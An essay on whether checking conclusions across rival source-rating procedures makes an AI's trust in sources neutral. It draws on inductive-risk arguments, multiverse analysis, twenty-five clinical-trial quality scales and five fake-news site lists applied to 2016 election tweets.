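# Checking conclusions across rival ways of rating sources: how far it makes an AI's trust neutral

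## Why compare rival ways of rating sources

A source-rating procedure is a stated method for using facts about a source to score, rank or label its reliability. The source may be a newspaper, a website, a forecaster or a clinical trial. Medical reviewers use such procedures to decide which trials to rely on, and misinformation researchers use them to sort websites. People who build AI systems that answer questions from web pages need something similar, whether or not they write it down, because web pages contradict one another and the system has to give some more weight than others.

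People who disagree about politics or medicine tend to disagree about which sources deserve trust, so a developer who picks the trusted sources by hand can be accused of taking sides. Fixing a procedure in advance and applying it to every source alike might avoid this. Critics respond with the relocation claim, which is that someone still had to make choices when writing the procedure, so a fixed rule only moves judgment from the single case to the rule. How far this claim is right, and whether comparing several rival procedures answers it, depend on what a procedure contains.

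### The parts of a procedure

Suppose a designer is creating a procedure to rate an invented newspaper, the Courier, and has to decide which features to count. She counts three and marks each out of 100: accuracy (the percentage of the paper's checked claims that fact-checkers confirmed), how well the paper corrects its errors, and how openly it names its owners. Another designer might count how often other papers cite it, or leave out ownership, reasoning that a secretive owner can still run an honest paper.

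The accuracy mark needs a reference class, which is the set of past claims the designer counts. Suppose fact-checkers confirmed 75 percent of the newspaper claims they checked from the past five years, and 90 percent of those from the past year. The paper may have hired better editors, or it may have had a lucky year with few checks. The five-year record has more data, but the one-year record is closer to the paper as it is today. For a medical question, another designer could reasonably count only health claims.

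The scoring rule then turns the marks into a single number. One simple rule is a weighted sum. With weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and marks of 80 for corrections and 50 for ownership, the Courier scores 0.6 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 71 on its five-year record and 80 on its record for the past year. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, those scores become 69 and 75. A designer who thinks a strength should never make up for a failing elsewhere might use the lowest of the three marks as the score, which gives the Courier 50 for either period.

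Last, the threshold is the score at which the label changes from unreliable to reliable. With a threshold of 70, the Courier is labeled reliable if it scores 71 and unreliable if it scores 69, and those two scores differ only because they use different weights.

### Inductive risk and the threshold

The best-developed support for the relocation claim is at the threshold, and comes from what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. It never quite goes away because testing a hypothesis is inductive, as Douglas (2009) points out in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, and a gap always remains between the evidence and the theory.

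Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Since no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his examples from factory quality control, someone testing whether a drug is free of a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient should demand far more evidence than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound.

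Elementary decision theory gives a formula for when to accept a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the loss from accepting it if it is false, and b the loss from rejecting it if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − p)a from accepting the claim and pb from rejecting it, so accepting is better when p is greater than a/(a + b). This threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal and 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. Evidence about the claim bears on p but not on how bad the two mistakes are.

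Suppose the claim is "this newspaper is reliable". If the label is wrong, it does little harm to a reader who wants a football score, but it may do great harm to one who wants the safe dose of a drug. A designer who sets one threshold for both has decided, perhaps without noticing, how many reliable papers to reject to keep out an unreliable one. Convention offers little guidance on where to set that threshold. Rudner cites a statistics textbook's statement that the usual significance levels of 5 and 1 percent became established without any rigid theoretical justification, and a round 60 or 70 on a reliability scale is no better justified.

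The same argument applies to steps well before the final label. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-read the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Calling a doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer and tends to weaken regulation, while calling it cancerous tends to burden industry unnecessarily. One industry-sponsored re-reading helped to loosen water-quality standards in Maine. A fact-checker faces much the same choice when marking a borderline article as fair or misleading, and such marks contribute to the Courier's accuracy score.

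An obvious answer is to publish the score, or a probability, and leave the verdict to the reader. Rudner had an answer to this: to state that the probability is p is to accept a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Douglas adds that any estimate of uncertainty has its own chance of error, and somebody has to decide whether that chance is small enough. Estimating the uncertainty, in her words, "pushes the value judgments back one level". That is close to the relocation claim itself, though she makes the point about scientists and not about rating rules. (Hedged reports have their defenders all the same, and an AI can hedge more finely than a label can.)

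Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the argument, holding that it adds nothing to the ordinary admission that knowledge is fallible. They argue that scientists have good epistemic reasons for their evidential thresholds. A significance test settles only whether the data show an effect, and scientists accept a theory later, after a variety of methods have eliminated the alternatives. They think social values would make matters worse, because people have no shared way of settling disagreements about them. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, denies that an ideal scientist is forced to make moral judgments in a way that refutes value-free science, but grants that in some cases she should. As he states it, the argument applies when the evidence leaves room for doubt, the choice is unavoidable, and the choice may affect things that matter ethically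 outside science.

A reliability label often meets all three conditions. People and programs act on it the day it appears, and rating a newspaper involves almost nothing like the slow elimination of alternatives on which Uygun Tunç and Tunç rely. Even if they were right in every case, a weaker form of the relocation claim would still hold. The choice between a five-year record and a one-year record need not be a moral one, but it still changes a score from 71 to 80.

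*Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes Douglas's book as allowing values to help manage uncertainty about the evidence, but not to take the place of evidence when scientists choose between hypotheses. By that standard, a designer may raise her threshold because errors would hurt people, but may not tune the weights until a paper she dislikes fails. However, a designer who broke this rule could publish the same numbers as one who followed it, and an outsider who saw only one procedure could not easily tell them apart.

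### The reply

Defenders of comparison can grant that every procedure for rating sources involves choices, and ask how much those choices affect the conclusions. An analyst applies every procedure they consider reasonable to the same material, and asserts a conclusion only if it follows under all of them. Such a conclusion is called robust. If a conclusion fails this test, the analyst leaves it unasserted, and denies it only if its denial follows under every procedure.

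Under a weaker version of the rule, the analyst fixes a share, say 90 percent, and asserts C if it follows under at least that share of the procedures in P. This allows more conclusions and prevents one eccentric procedure from blocking every conclusion. Under the strict rule, enlarging P never adds to the list of robust conclusions, and a second copy of a procedure changes nothing. Under the weaker rule, new procedures can raise or lower the share that supports C, and adding near-copies of one procedure can move it across the threshold. Rudner's argument also applies to the choice of 90 percent, since that is another threshold.

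The strict rule makes conclusions partly neutral. A robust conclusion does not depend on which admitted procedure anyone chooses, so the complaint that other weights would have given another answer fails if P, the set of admitted procedures, already contains those weights. But it does depend on which procedures the analyst admitted, and people can also dispute who gets to decide that. If P has a single member, everything that procedure implies counts as robust, but if P includes every conceivable procedure, even one that ranks sources in reverse order, no conclusion about their reliability does.

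The wider idea of robustness goes back to Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model of a living population simplifies, so a result may come from the simplification rather than the biology. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption, and calling a result robust if all the models lead to it. He wrote, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". An essay on his work, *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, links the phrase to old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and adds that Levins never meant the method as a guarantee of truth.

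His example of a fragile result explains the caution. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number the environment can carry. The equation implies that a high r leads to a smaller average population, and so does a quite different model of predators and prey. The two models agree because in both, a high r also speeds the crash when numbers exceed K, an effect nobody intended in defining r. Adding a term for outside predation to the first equation can reverse the result.

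Levins also faced a rating problem in his own work when he wanted to measure niche breadth, which is how widely a species spreads over different conditions. Two formulas met his requirements, log B = −Σ p log p and 1/B = Σ p², where B is the breadth and p is the proportion of the species found in each collection. Since neither was the "true" measure, he advised biologists to report both. His figures for ten kinds of Puerto Rican fruit fly give *D. latifasciaeformis* the broadest niche under both formulas (15.5 and 15.7) and *D. repleta* the narrowest (5.5 and 4.2), but the order of some species in between changes. For example, *D. melanogaster* ranks above one unnamed species on the first formula (14.4 to 13.9) and below it on the second (10.5 to 12.0).

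### How to run the check

Psychologists have since turned the idea into a procedure. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, note that researchers make many small decisions between collecting data and analysing it, and that several options are often equally defensible. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis across all the defensible options. They demonstrate it on a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that fertility across the menstrual cycle shifts women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

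For the first sample, of 275 women, Steegen and colleagues began by listing the choices: five definitions of the fertile and infertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to sort women into single and attached, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her co-workers, which made it hard for the original team to call them unreasonable. The options give 180 combinations (5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2). Sixty of these were inconsistent, because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to place the rest within the cycle. The team ran the same test on each of the remaining 120 versions of the data.

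The original analysis had found a statistically significant effect on religiosity, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The effect was significant in 7 of the 120 versions, and in the second sample, of 502 women, it was significant in 88 of 210. A grid of all the results showed which choices mattered. For social attitudes, the result depended a good deal on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single or as attached. When results split like this and no good argument favours one option, Steegen and colleagues recommend reserving judgment.

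The routine applies to sources with little change. A second invented paper, the Ledger, has marks of 60 for corrections, 40 for ownership and, for accuracy, 60 over five years and 50 over the past year. Allowing two reference classes, two scoring rules (weighted sum and lowest mark), two sets of weights and two thresholds (60 and 70) gives 16 combinations. Weights don't affect the lowest mark, so four of the combinations are duplicates, which leaves 12 procedures. These produce six pairs of scores, each compared with both thresholds.

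| Past claims counted | Scoring rule | Courier | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Weighted sum, 60/20/20 | 71 | 56 |
| Five years | Weighted sum, 40/30/30 | 69 | 54 |
| Five years | Lowest mark | 50 | 40 |
| Past year | Weighted sum, 60/20/20 | 80 | 50 |
| Past year | Weighted sum, 40/30/30 | 75 | 50 |
| Past year | Lowest mark | 50 | 40 |

The Courier outscores the Ledger under all 12 procedures, and the Ledger falls short of the threshold under all 12, so both conclusions are robust. "The Courier is reliable" holds under only 7 of the 12, or 58 percent, so the strict rule forbids asserting it. If the analyst had mistakenly counted the four duplicates, the share would have been 7 of 16, or 44 percent, which is no longer a majority.

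Of the two robust conclusions, the ranking of the Courier above the Ledger is much more secure. The conclusion that the Ledger is not reliable would fail if a threshold of 50 were allowed, because the Ledger would then count as reliable under every weighted sum. The Courier has the higher mark on every feature in both periods, so no choice of positive weights can reverse the ranking. Only a procedure that counts some other feature could do that.

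Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, a close relative of the multiverse. It plots the result of every specification, or complete set of analytic choices, directly above the choices that produced it, so that a reader can see which ones raise or lower the result. Their *Specification curve analysis* (2020) describes three steps: identify the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant; display the results; and test them jointly. They tried the method on three published findings about distinctively Black names and hurricanes with female names, and one proved robust, one weak and one not robust at all. The joint test checks whether the results together are compatible with there being no effect. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a Harvard Business School guide, lists possible measures for this test, including the median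 effect and the share of specifications that give a significant effect in the predicted direction. That share is the closest thing in this literature to the weaker rule for sources.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what goes on the list. Simonsohn and colleagues focus on decisions that aren't guided by theory or by beliefs about the subject, and they acknowledge the objection that some alternative specifications make little sense. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are truly arbitrary and when one is better justified than the rest. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, build on this and distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones. In a test of perception, a researcher can defend scoring people by their percentage of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a habit of answering yes, but the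 two measure different things. Similarly, one procedure may score a newspaper's accuracy and another its openness about ownership. If they disagree about the Courier, it may be because they measure different qualities.

Short and colleagues advise analysts to record which combinations they exclude and why, so that readers can check the exclusions for bias too. Choosing the combinations still takes judgment. Steegen and colleagues call their method "inherently subjective" and set no figure at which a result becomes robust. They defend it on the grounds that presenting one combination of choices as if it were the only one misleads people more. They argue that announcing the choices in advance doesn't solve that problem, because the result still comes from one combination. Similarly, a designer who publishes her rating procedure before looking at any newspaper can't bend the rule for one she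 dislikes, but her ratings still depend on one combination of choices.

Researchers have applied rival procedures to the same drug trials, tweets, news outlets and forecasters, so we can test the reply on real cases. The first question is which of three kinds of conclusion survive a change of procedure, namely labels for single sources, rankings, or averages over many sources. The second is what agreement shows, since procedures with a shared flaw will agree as readily as sound ones. The third is what an AI can still assert when the admitted procedures disagree.

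## Twenty-five quality scales applied to the same drug trials

The first case comes from medicine, where the sources are clinical trials. To find out whether a drug works, reviewers combine the results of its trials in a meta-analysis. Flawed trials can distort the combined result, so many reviewers rate the trials first. One way is to use a quality scale, which gives each trial points for features such as the random assignment of patients and adds them up. Reviewers then use a threshold score to split the trials into high and low quality.

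Jüni, Altman and Egger (2001), in *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials*, cite a survey of 204 reviews in medical journals. Reviewers assessed trial quality in 78 of them and used a scale in 52 of those. The scales vary widely in length and coverage, and many include items not known to have much bearing on whether a trial's result is right. One widely used scale has items on how the authors present their data.

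Jüni had already led a test of how much the choice of scale matters. In a 1999 study in the medical journal JAMA, he and his co-workers rated 17 trials of one drug on each of 25 published scales.

### Relative risk and pooling

The trials compared standard heparin, an old blood thinner, with a newer form called low-molecular-weight heparin. Surgeons use both to prevent deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can form in a deep vein after an operation. Earlier meta-analyses of the two drugs had reached contrasting conclusions.

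The relative risk is the share of patients who get a clot on the newer drug, divided by the share who get one on the standard drug. If 15 of 100 patients get a clot on the newer drug and 20 of 100 on the standard one, the relative risk is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. A figure below 1 means that a smaller share of patients got a clot on the newer drug. The 95 percent confidence interval (CI) is the range of relative risks compatible with the data at the conventional 5 percent significance level. If it includes 1, the difference between the drugs is not statistically significant.

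Pooling is a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Reviewers usually average the logarithms:

log(pooled relative risk) = Σ w log(relative risk) / Σ w

The weight of each trial, w, is commonly 1 divided by the variance of its estimate. Suppose a large trial has a relative risk of 0.9 and a weight of 4, and a small trial has a relative risk of 0.6 and a weight of 1. Their pooled relative risk is 0.83. With the same trial data, the high-quality result becomes 0.9 if a scale rates only the small trial low-quality, and 0.6 if it rates only the large one low-quality.

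### What changed with the scale

For each scale, Jüni's team pooled the high-quality and low-quality trials separately. The table shows the lowest and highest pooled relative risks in each group.

| Trials | Lowest relative risk (95% CI) | Highest relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 0.63 (0.44 to 0.90) | 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) |
| Low-quality | 0.52 (0.24 to 1.09) | 1.13 (0.70 to 1.82) |

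Under 6 of the scales, the high-quality trials gave a relative risk close to 1, with no significant advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials showed that it protected patients better. A reviewer using one of these scales could have concluded that poor trials had created the apparent benefit. Under 7 scales the pattern was reversed, and a reviewer could have concluded that poor trials had hidden the benefit. Under the other 12, the two groups of trials gave similar results.

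One conclusion passes the strict rule. Patients on the newer drug had fewer clots in the high-quality trials whichever scale was used to select those trials, since the highest of the 25 results was 0.90. This doesn't hold for the low-quality trials, where at least one scale gave a result above 1.

The claim that good trials show a significant advantage for the newer drug fails because it is false under the 6 scales, though it is true under the 7. The other 12 scales gave similar results in the two groups, but those results could be significant or not, so the claim could be true or false under these scales. Even if it were true under all 12, it would hold under only 19 of 25 scales, or 76 percent, and would also fail a 90 percent threshold.

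The scales disagree about whether poor trials show a larger or smaller benefit from the drug than good ones. The claim that poor trials exaggerate the benefit, which is the usual reason for rating trials, therefore holds up even less well across the scales.

Some of this conflict comes from the significance threshold rather than the scales. The intervals for the two most extreme results for high-quality trials overlap between 0.67 and 0.90, so a true relative risk of 0.8 fits both. Only one interval excludes 1, so only that result counts as significant. A reviewer who reported the range of estimates would have found less disagreement than one who reported whether each scale gave a significant result.

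The agreement of all 25 scales on direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all sort the same 17 trials, and any two high-quality groups are likely to share many of them. If most of the trials had the same fault, re-sorting them would not reveal it. The comparison also relies on splitting the trials by quality, and *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, a conference abstract, reports that this can introduce selection bias.

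### The complaint about old scales

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), who developed one of the 25 scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, a letter to JAMA. They agreed that readers should be critical of how much the scales differ. But they had revised their checklist since developing it in 1990, and reviewers of back-pain research were already using the new version. Jüni's team had adopted an older collection of scales that contained the 1991 version. Assendelft and colleagues called this an unfair picture of how research groups had progressed.

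This is a dispute about which procedures to admit. To make the drug's significant advantage robust, someone would have to show that all 6 scales that contradict it are out of date, as well as any of the 12 that also contradict it. Replacing one checklist with its successor could move one scale between the groups of 6, 7 and 12, but most of the conflict would remain.

Popularity is a poor guide to which scales to include. The Jadad scale became widely used in systematic reviews, but in *The merits of measuring the quality of clinical trials* (2009) its creator agreed with most of a persistent critic's objections. He conceded that the scale was narrow and that little evidence of its benefit had appeared since the early studies.

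### Components instead of scores

Jüni's team recommended giving up summary scores and looking at the relevant features of a trial one at a time, which is known as the component approach. They examined three components:

- Concealed allocation means that the staff who enrol patients can't foresee which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor who holds an envelope up to the light can steer a sicker patient away from one group.
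- Blinded outcome assessment means that whoever decides whether a patient has a clot doesn't know which drug the patient received.
- Handling of withdrawals matters because patients who leave a trial often differ from those who stay. Some leave because they have become worse.

A total score can hide all of this. Jüni and colleagues point out that if scores show no relation to the trials' results, it may be that no component matters, that one matters but carries too few points to affect the total, or that two matter in opposite directions and cancel out. If scores do show a relation, the reviewer still has to find out which component is responsible.

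In the heparin trials, the summary scores, concealment and the handling of withdrawals were not significantly related to the size of the drug's effect, but blinding of the assessors was. Trials with unblinded assessment exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35 percent on average (95 percent CI 1 to 57 percent, P = 0.046).

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because its interval nearly reaches zero and it is based on 17 trials. Three independent tests at the 5 percent level would also have about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one false positive even if no component mattered.

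The mechanism is plausible, though. Doctors generally confirm a deep vein clot from a scan or an X-ray. According to Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, knowledge of the treatment may influence outcomes such as the reading of an X-ray, but usually does not influence outcomes such as death from any cause.

### Other collections of trials

By 2001, Jüni and colleagues could draw on four studies that had compared components across large numbers of trials. These studies use odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event rather than its probability but can be read much like relative risks. In all four, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment showed larger benefits, with odds ratios 30 percent lower on average (interval 20 to 38 percent).

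Findings on the other components were less consistent. Two larger studies found that trials without double blinding moderately exaggerated benefits, while one smaller study found no effect and another found a substantial one. The two studies that examined withdrawals defined the problem differently and found no clear effect. So other research gave mixed support to the component that mattered in the heparin trials. The component it supported best had shown no significant effect in those trials.

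Summary scores did better in a larger collection. Moher, Cook and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the quality of reports of randomised trials*, rated 127 trials from 11 meta-analyses on a scale of 1 to 5. Low-scoring trials showed 34 percent more benefit than high-scoring ones, and trials with inadequate concealment showed 37 percent more than those with adequate concealment. The team saw no compelling reason to prefer either scales or components over the other.

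They also tried different ways of using the scores:

| Trials included | Odds ratio (95% CI) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, scores ignored | 0.61 (0.57 to 0.65) | 39% |
| Low-scoring trials only | 0.48 (0.43 to 0.54) | 52% |
| High-scoring trials only | 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77) | 29% |
| All trials, weighted by score | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.71) | 35% |

Here the treatments helped on average under every option, and the effect was always significant, but the estimated size of the benefit ranged from 29 to 52 percent. This result is more stable than the heparin one, but the test was easier. Moher's team changed how they used a score but never changed the scale. They also averaged over different treatments, so a doctor can learn little from the result about any one of them.

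Raters gave the trial reports an average score of 2.74 when identifying details were masked and 2.55 when they were not. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the reports and the scale were the same in both cases.

The last row of the table multiplies each trial's ordinary weight by its quality score, a method that Jüni and colleagues reject. A trial that scores 40 out of 100 then gets the same weight as one that scores 80 but has half as much data. A biased trial still pulls the average in the wrong direction, though less strongly. Some researchers still defend quality scores, including Doi, who argues in *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making* that they have an appropriate use in meta-analysis and that conventional models ignore information about the studies.

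Balk and colleagues raised the most serious difficulty for the component approach in *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002). They tested 24 individual quality measures from published scales on 276 trials in 26 meta-analyses, covering heart disease, infectious disease, children's medicine and surgery. They chose only meta-analyses whose trials disagreed significantly, so if quality explained such disagreements, they had a good chance of detecting it.

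None of the 24 measures was significantly related to the trials' results overall. *Quality of studies included* notes that these measures included double blinding and concealed allocation. Within single medical areas, Balk's team found seven significant relations, but their directions were inconsistent. Testing 24 measures in each of four areas would take 96 tests, and about five would come out significant by chance.

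Balk's team concluded that a measure may be useful in a well-defined area where evidence supports it, but that nobody can assume it works elsewhere. Jüni and colleagues had similarly argued for components on the grounds that their importance and the direction of the bias depend on the setting. If so, a reviewer needs evidence about the setting before choosing what to check, and often there won't be much.

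### Choosing the components

The component approach removes only the choice of weights. For the invented Courier, it would mean publishing the three marks without combining them. The designer would still have chosen which features to mark, and a reader deciding whether to rely on the Courier would still have to combine the marks somehow, even if only in their head.

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, ran into both problems. In its earlier guidance, *Summary assessments of the risk of bias*, it discouraged scales but accepted that any overall assessment depends on the relative importance of different features, and left reviewers to judge which mattered most. Its review groups also had different lists of what to check. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* found that 70 percent of the groups recommended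 checking how a trial generated its random sequence, while 42 percent recommended checking whether the analysis kept patients in their original groups. Some groups recommended components that had nothing to do with bias.

Reviewers must also choose how to treat missing information. Jüni and colleagues mention 122 antidepressant trials, of which only one specified its method of randomisation. A reviewer who counts an unreported method as a failure will mark down the other 121 on that item, including any that were well run. If the reviewer rates the quality of the reporting instead, a biased trial with a thorough write-up will get full credit.

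Cochrane has since standardised the list in its current tool, RoB 2, which has five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers must use all five and may not add any. They answer set questions in each domain, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk.

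RoB 2 has no summary score of the kind the quality scales gave. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (2022), a set of training slides, says that quality scales should not be used in Cochrane reviews, because different scales lead to different conclusions and there is no empirical basis for weighting the items. RoB 2 does give an overall rating, which is normally the worst of its five judgements, following the same lowest-mark rule that gave the Courier 50.

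That rule is also a choice. Suppose one trial has a high risk of bias in one domain and a low risk in the other four, while a second trial has "some concerns" in three domains and a low risk in two. RoB 2 normally rates the first trial worse. A reviewer who gave one point for "some concerns" and two for high risk would rate the second trial worse, by 3 points to 2.

Reviewers also still have to weigh flaws in different domains against one another. According to Higgins and colleagues, a high risk in any domain should mean much the same for the result. If a problem isn't serious enough for that, reviewers should override the algorithm and explain why. They may also raise the overall rating to high when they have concerns about several domains. They make these judgments case by case and in writing, so outsiders can check their reasons.

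Experts still disagree about the list. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) built a rival tool, described in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, because they considered RoB 2 too complicated. They also cited studies in which raters using RoB 2 often reached different judgements. They began with 29 candidate items and surveyed 13 of their panel members about what each item measured. A majority thought 10 items concerned bias and 9 did not. The members disagreed substantially about the other 10.

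The panel chose seven core items, including one on whether the trial analysed patients in their assigned groups. Four of the first five junior reviewers to try the tool got that item wrong, so the panel removed it from the core list and widened an existing item on missing data to cover part of the problem. This is a sensible reason to change a tool that beginners will use, but it concerns the raters, not how much the flaw distorts a trial.

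A reviewer could now rate the same trials with both tools and assert only what holds under each. Cochrane's standards allow reviewers to use several tools but require them to base their main analysis and conclusions on RoB 2, for consistency across reviews. This makes Cochrane reviews easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a conclusion would have held under the rival tool.

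## Five lists of fake-news sites applied to the same tweets

With only 17 heparin trials, a quality scale could change the result by moving a few trials from one group to the other. Differences in how rival ratings label a few popular websites can matter a great deal even in a study of a million tweets, because those sites can account for so many of the tweets.

Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, tested this on links shared on Twitter around the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers can't check every article on that scale, so they usually count an article as fake news if the site that published it is on a list of fake-news sites. Each list is therefore a way of rating sources. More than 20 studies had relied on the lists that the team compared.

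### The lists and the tweets

| List | Sites | How the compilers chose sites |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) | 1,183 | Staff examine wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation |
| Zimdars | 786 | Scholars and librarians examine features such as domain names and writing style |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu | 673 | The authors merged five existing lists, including PolitiFact's |
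| PolitiFact | 327 | Fact-checkers worked with Facebook to list the fake-news sites people shared most there during the election |
| Daily Dot | 175 | This news site drew largely on existing lists |

The five lists contain 1,884 different sites. About half of these are on only one list, and 5.7 percent are on all five. The low overlap is partly due to the Daily Dot's list, which has only 175 sites, so at most 9.3 percent of the total could have been on all five. PolitiFact's list and Allcott's are the most similar pair, as expected, because Allcott's team copied PolitiFact's list into its own, so the two aren't independent.

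Newer lists also overlap little. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two lists of unreliable sites into one dataset. Only 193 of its 2,672 sites (7.2 percent) were on both lists.

Bozarth's team also used three lists of mainstream news sites, with between 1,685 and 5,497 sites each. The admitted procedures are the 15 pairs of one fake-news list and one mainstream list. The tweets came from daily random samples of 5,000 that mentioned Trump and 5,000 that mentioned Clinton. The team kept those from December 2015 to the start of January 2017 that linked to a site on any of the lists, which left about a million tweets and 244,000 articles.

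### How much of the news was fake

The team measured the share of fake news as F/(F + M), where F is the number of tweets linking to sites on the fake-news list and M is the number linking to sites on the mainstream list. This share was below 3 percent with some pairs of lists and above 40 percent with others. The choice of mainstream list made little difference to this or any later result.

Much of the spread comes from sites of mixed factual quality, which are unreliable but do not simply make up their stories. Four of the five lists put these sites in a separate category. When the team stopped counting them as fake, the range fell to 1.3–20.1 percent.

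Mixed sites matter so much because they are popular. On average, they received between 700 and 2,400 tweets each, depending on the list, compared with 150 to 660 for a mainstream site. Adding one popular, slanted site to a list can therefore increase the fake-news total more than adding several obscure sites that invent everything.

Bozarth and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to these sites. That is fair in percentage points, since dropping the sites roughly halves the range. But the ratio between the highest and lowest figures hardly falls, because 20.1 percent is still about 15 times 1.3 percent. List length explains some of the remaining difference, since longer lists catch more tweets.

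Some of this spread comes from lists measuring different things rather than disagreeing. A list of sites that fabricate stories measures something different from a list of unreliable sites, much like the two ways of scoring a perception test that Short and colleagues describe. An analyst can report the two categories separately. *The role of the big geographic sort in online news circulation*, a study of Reddit users, did this with the same five sources, separating 933 fake sites from 1,801 low-credibility ones.

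The choice of list may also help explain why earlier studies conflict. Silverman reported in 2016 that the top fake stories were sometimes shared more than twice as often as major outlets' top stories, while Allcott and Gentzkow estimated in 2017 that the average adult saw and remembered about one fake article during the election. But Silverman counted shares of the most successful stories, while Allcott and Gentzkow estimated what people remembered, so their results could have differed even with identical lists.

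One weak conclusion about the level holds under all 15 pairs, that fewer than half of the tweets linking to news sites on a pair's two lists linked to fake-news sites. It still held when the team added tweets that mentioned "Hillary", though the top of the range rose to 47.7 percent. But whether most accounts had posted at least one fake-news link depends on the list, since the share that had ranged from 3.9 to 55.7 percent.

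The share of posts counted as low-credibility can depend as much on the denominator as on the list of sites. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X (formerly Twitter), labels 0.82 percent of its records as low-credibility and 1.38 percent as high-credibility, so low-credibility posts make up 37 percent of the records with either label. The study uses a single merged list of unreliable sites, which includes some that MBFC rates as mixed.

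### Trends, topics and scandals

The team then calculated the share of fake news for each day and asked whether it was rising. They removed weekly patterns and random variation, tested whether the remaining series was stable, and fitted a straight line if it was not. The table shows the most common result for each period.

| Period | Tweets about | Most common result | Pairs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
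| Primaries | Trump | Rise | 10 of 15 |
| Primaries | Clinton | No trend | 9 of 15 |
| Primaries | Either | Tie between a rise and no trend | 7 of 15 each |
| General election | Trump | Rise | 15 of 15 |
| General election | Clinton | Rise | 15 of 15 |
| General election | Either | Rise | 15 of 15 |
| After the election | Trump | Fall | 10 of 15 |
| After the election | Clinton | Rise | 12 of 15 |
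| After the election | Either | Rise | 10 of 15 |

Only the rise during the general election passes the strict rule, and relaxing the rule to 90 percent of pairs would add no other findings. The rise appears in all 15 pairs, but its size varies. For tweets about either candidate, the median increase was about 0.07 percentage points a day, or roughly 11 points over the five months.

Fifteen out of fifteen is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the mainstream lists hardly affect the results. The test is closer to five out of five, and some of those five fake-news lists borrow from others.

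Another reason for caution is that the compilers may have paid most attention to sites that were active during the general election. Bozarth and colleagues suggest this is one reason the lists agree best in that period. It could also have created part of the rise. If compilers noticed sites because their stories were spreading in autumn 2016, links to those sites would tend to peak then, even if fake news as a whole had not increased. PolitiFact's list is especially prone to this problem because it consists of sites that people shared widely during the election, and the Allcott list inherited the problem.

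Ruiz Iglesias and Zimmerman (2026) argue in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that MBFC's ratings are one person's opinions and don't meet basic standards of academic rigour. Following their advice would remove MBFC's fake-news and mainstream lists, leaving 8 pairs, and the general-election rise would still hold under all 8.

The team sorted articles into topics using software that groups them by vocabulary, then paid workers to check a sample. This produced 15 usable topics covering 49 percent of the articles. Fake and mainstream sites differed significantly on nine of them. On average, the election itself, including polls and primaries, made up 22.5 percent of mainstream articles but less than 15 percent of fake ones. Clinton's email scandal made up about 10 percent of fake articles, twice its share of mainstream ones.

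All nine differences kept their direction under every pair. This is partly because the team chose topics on which the average difference across the pairs was clear. A topic that fake sites emphasised under some lists and neglected under others would probably not have been chosen. So the finding is better evidence for particular claims, such as that fake sites gave more of their coverage to Clinton's emails, than for the general claim that topic differences keep their direction when the list changes.

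Results for campaign events were mixed. The team estimated whether the share of fake news rose or fell in the few days after scandals and after scheduled events such as debates. The share generally fell after scheduled events whichever lists the team used, perhaps because mainstream outlets covered these events so heavily that M grew faster than F.

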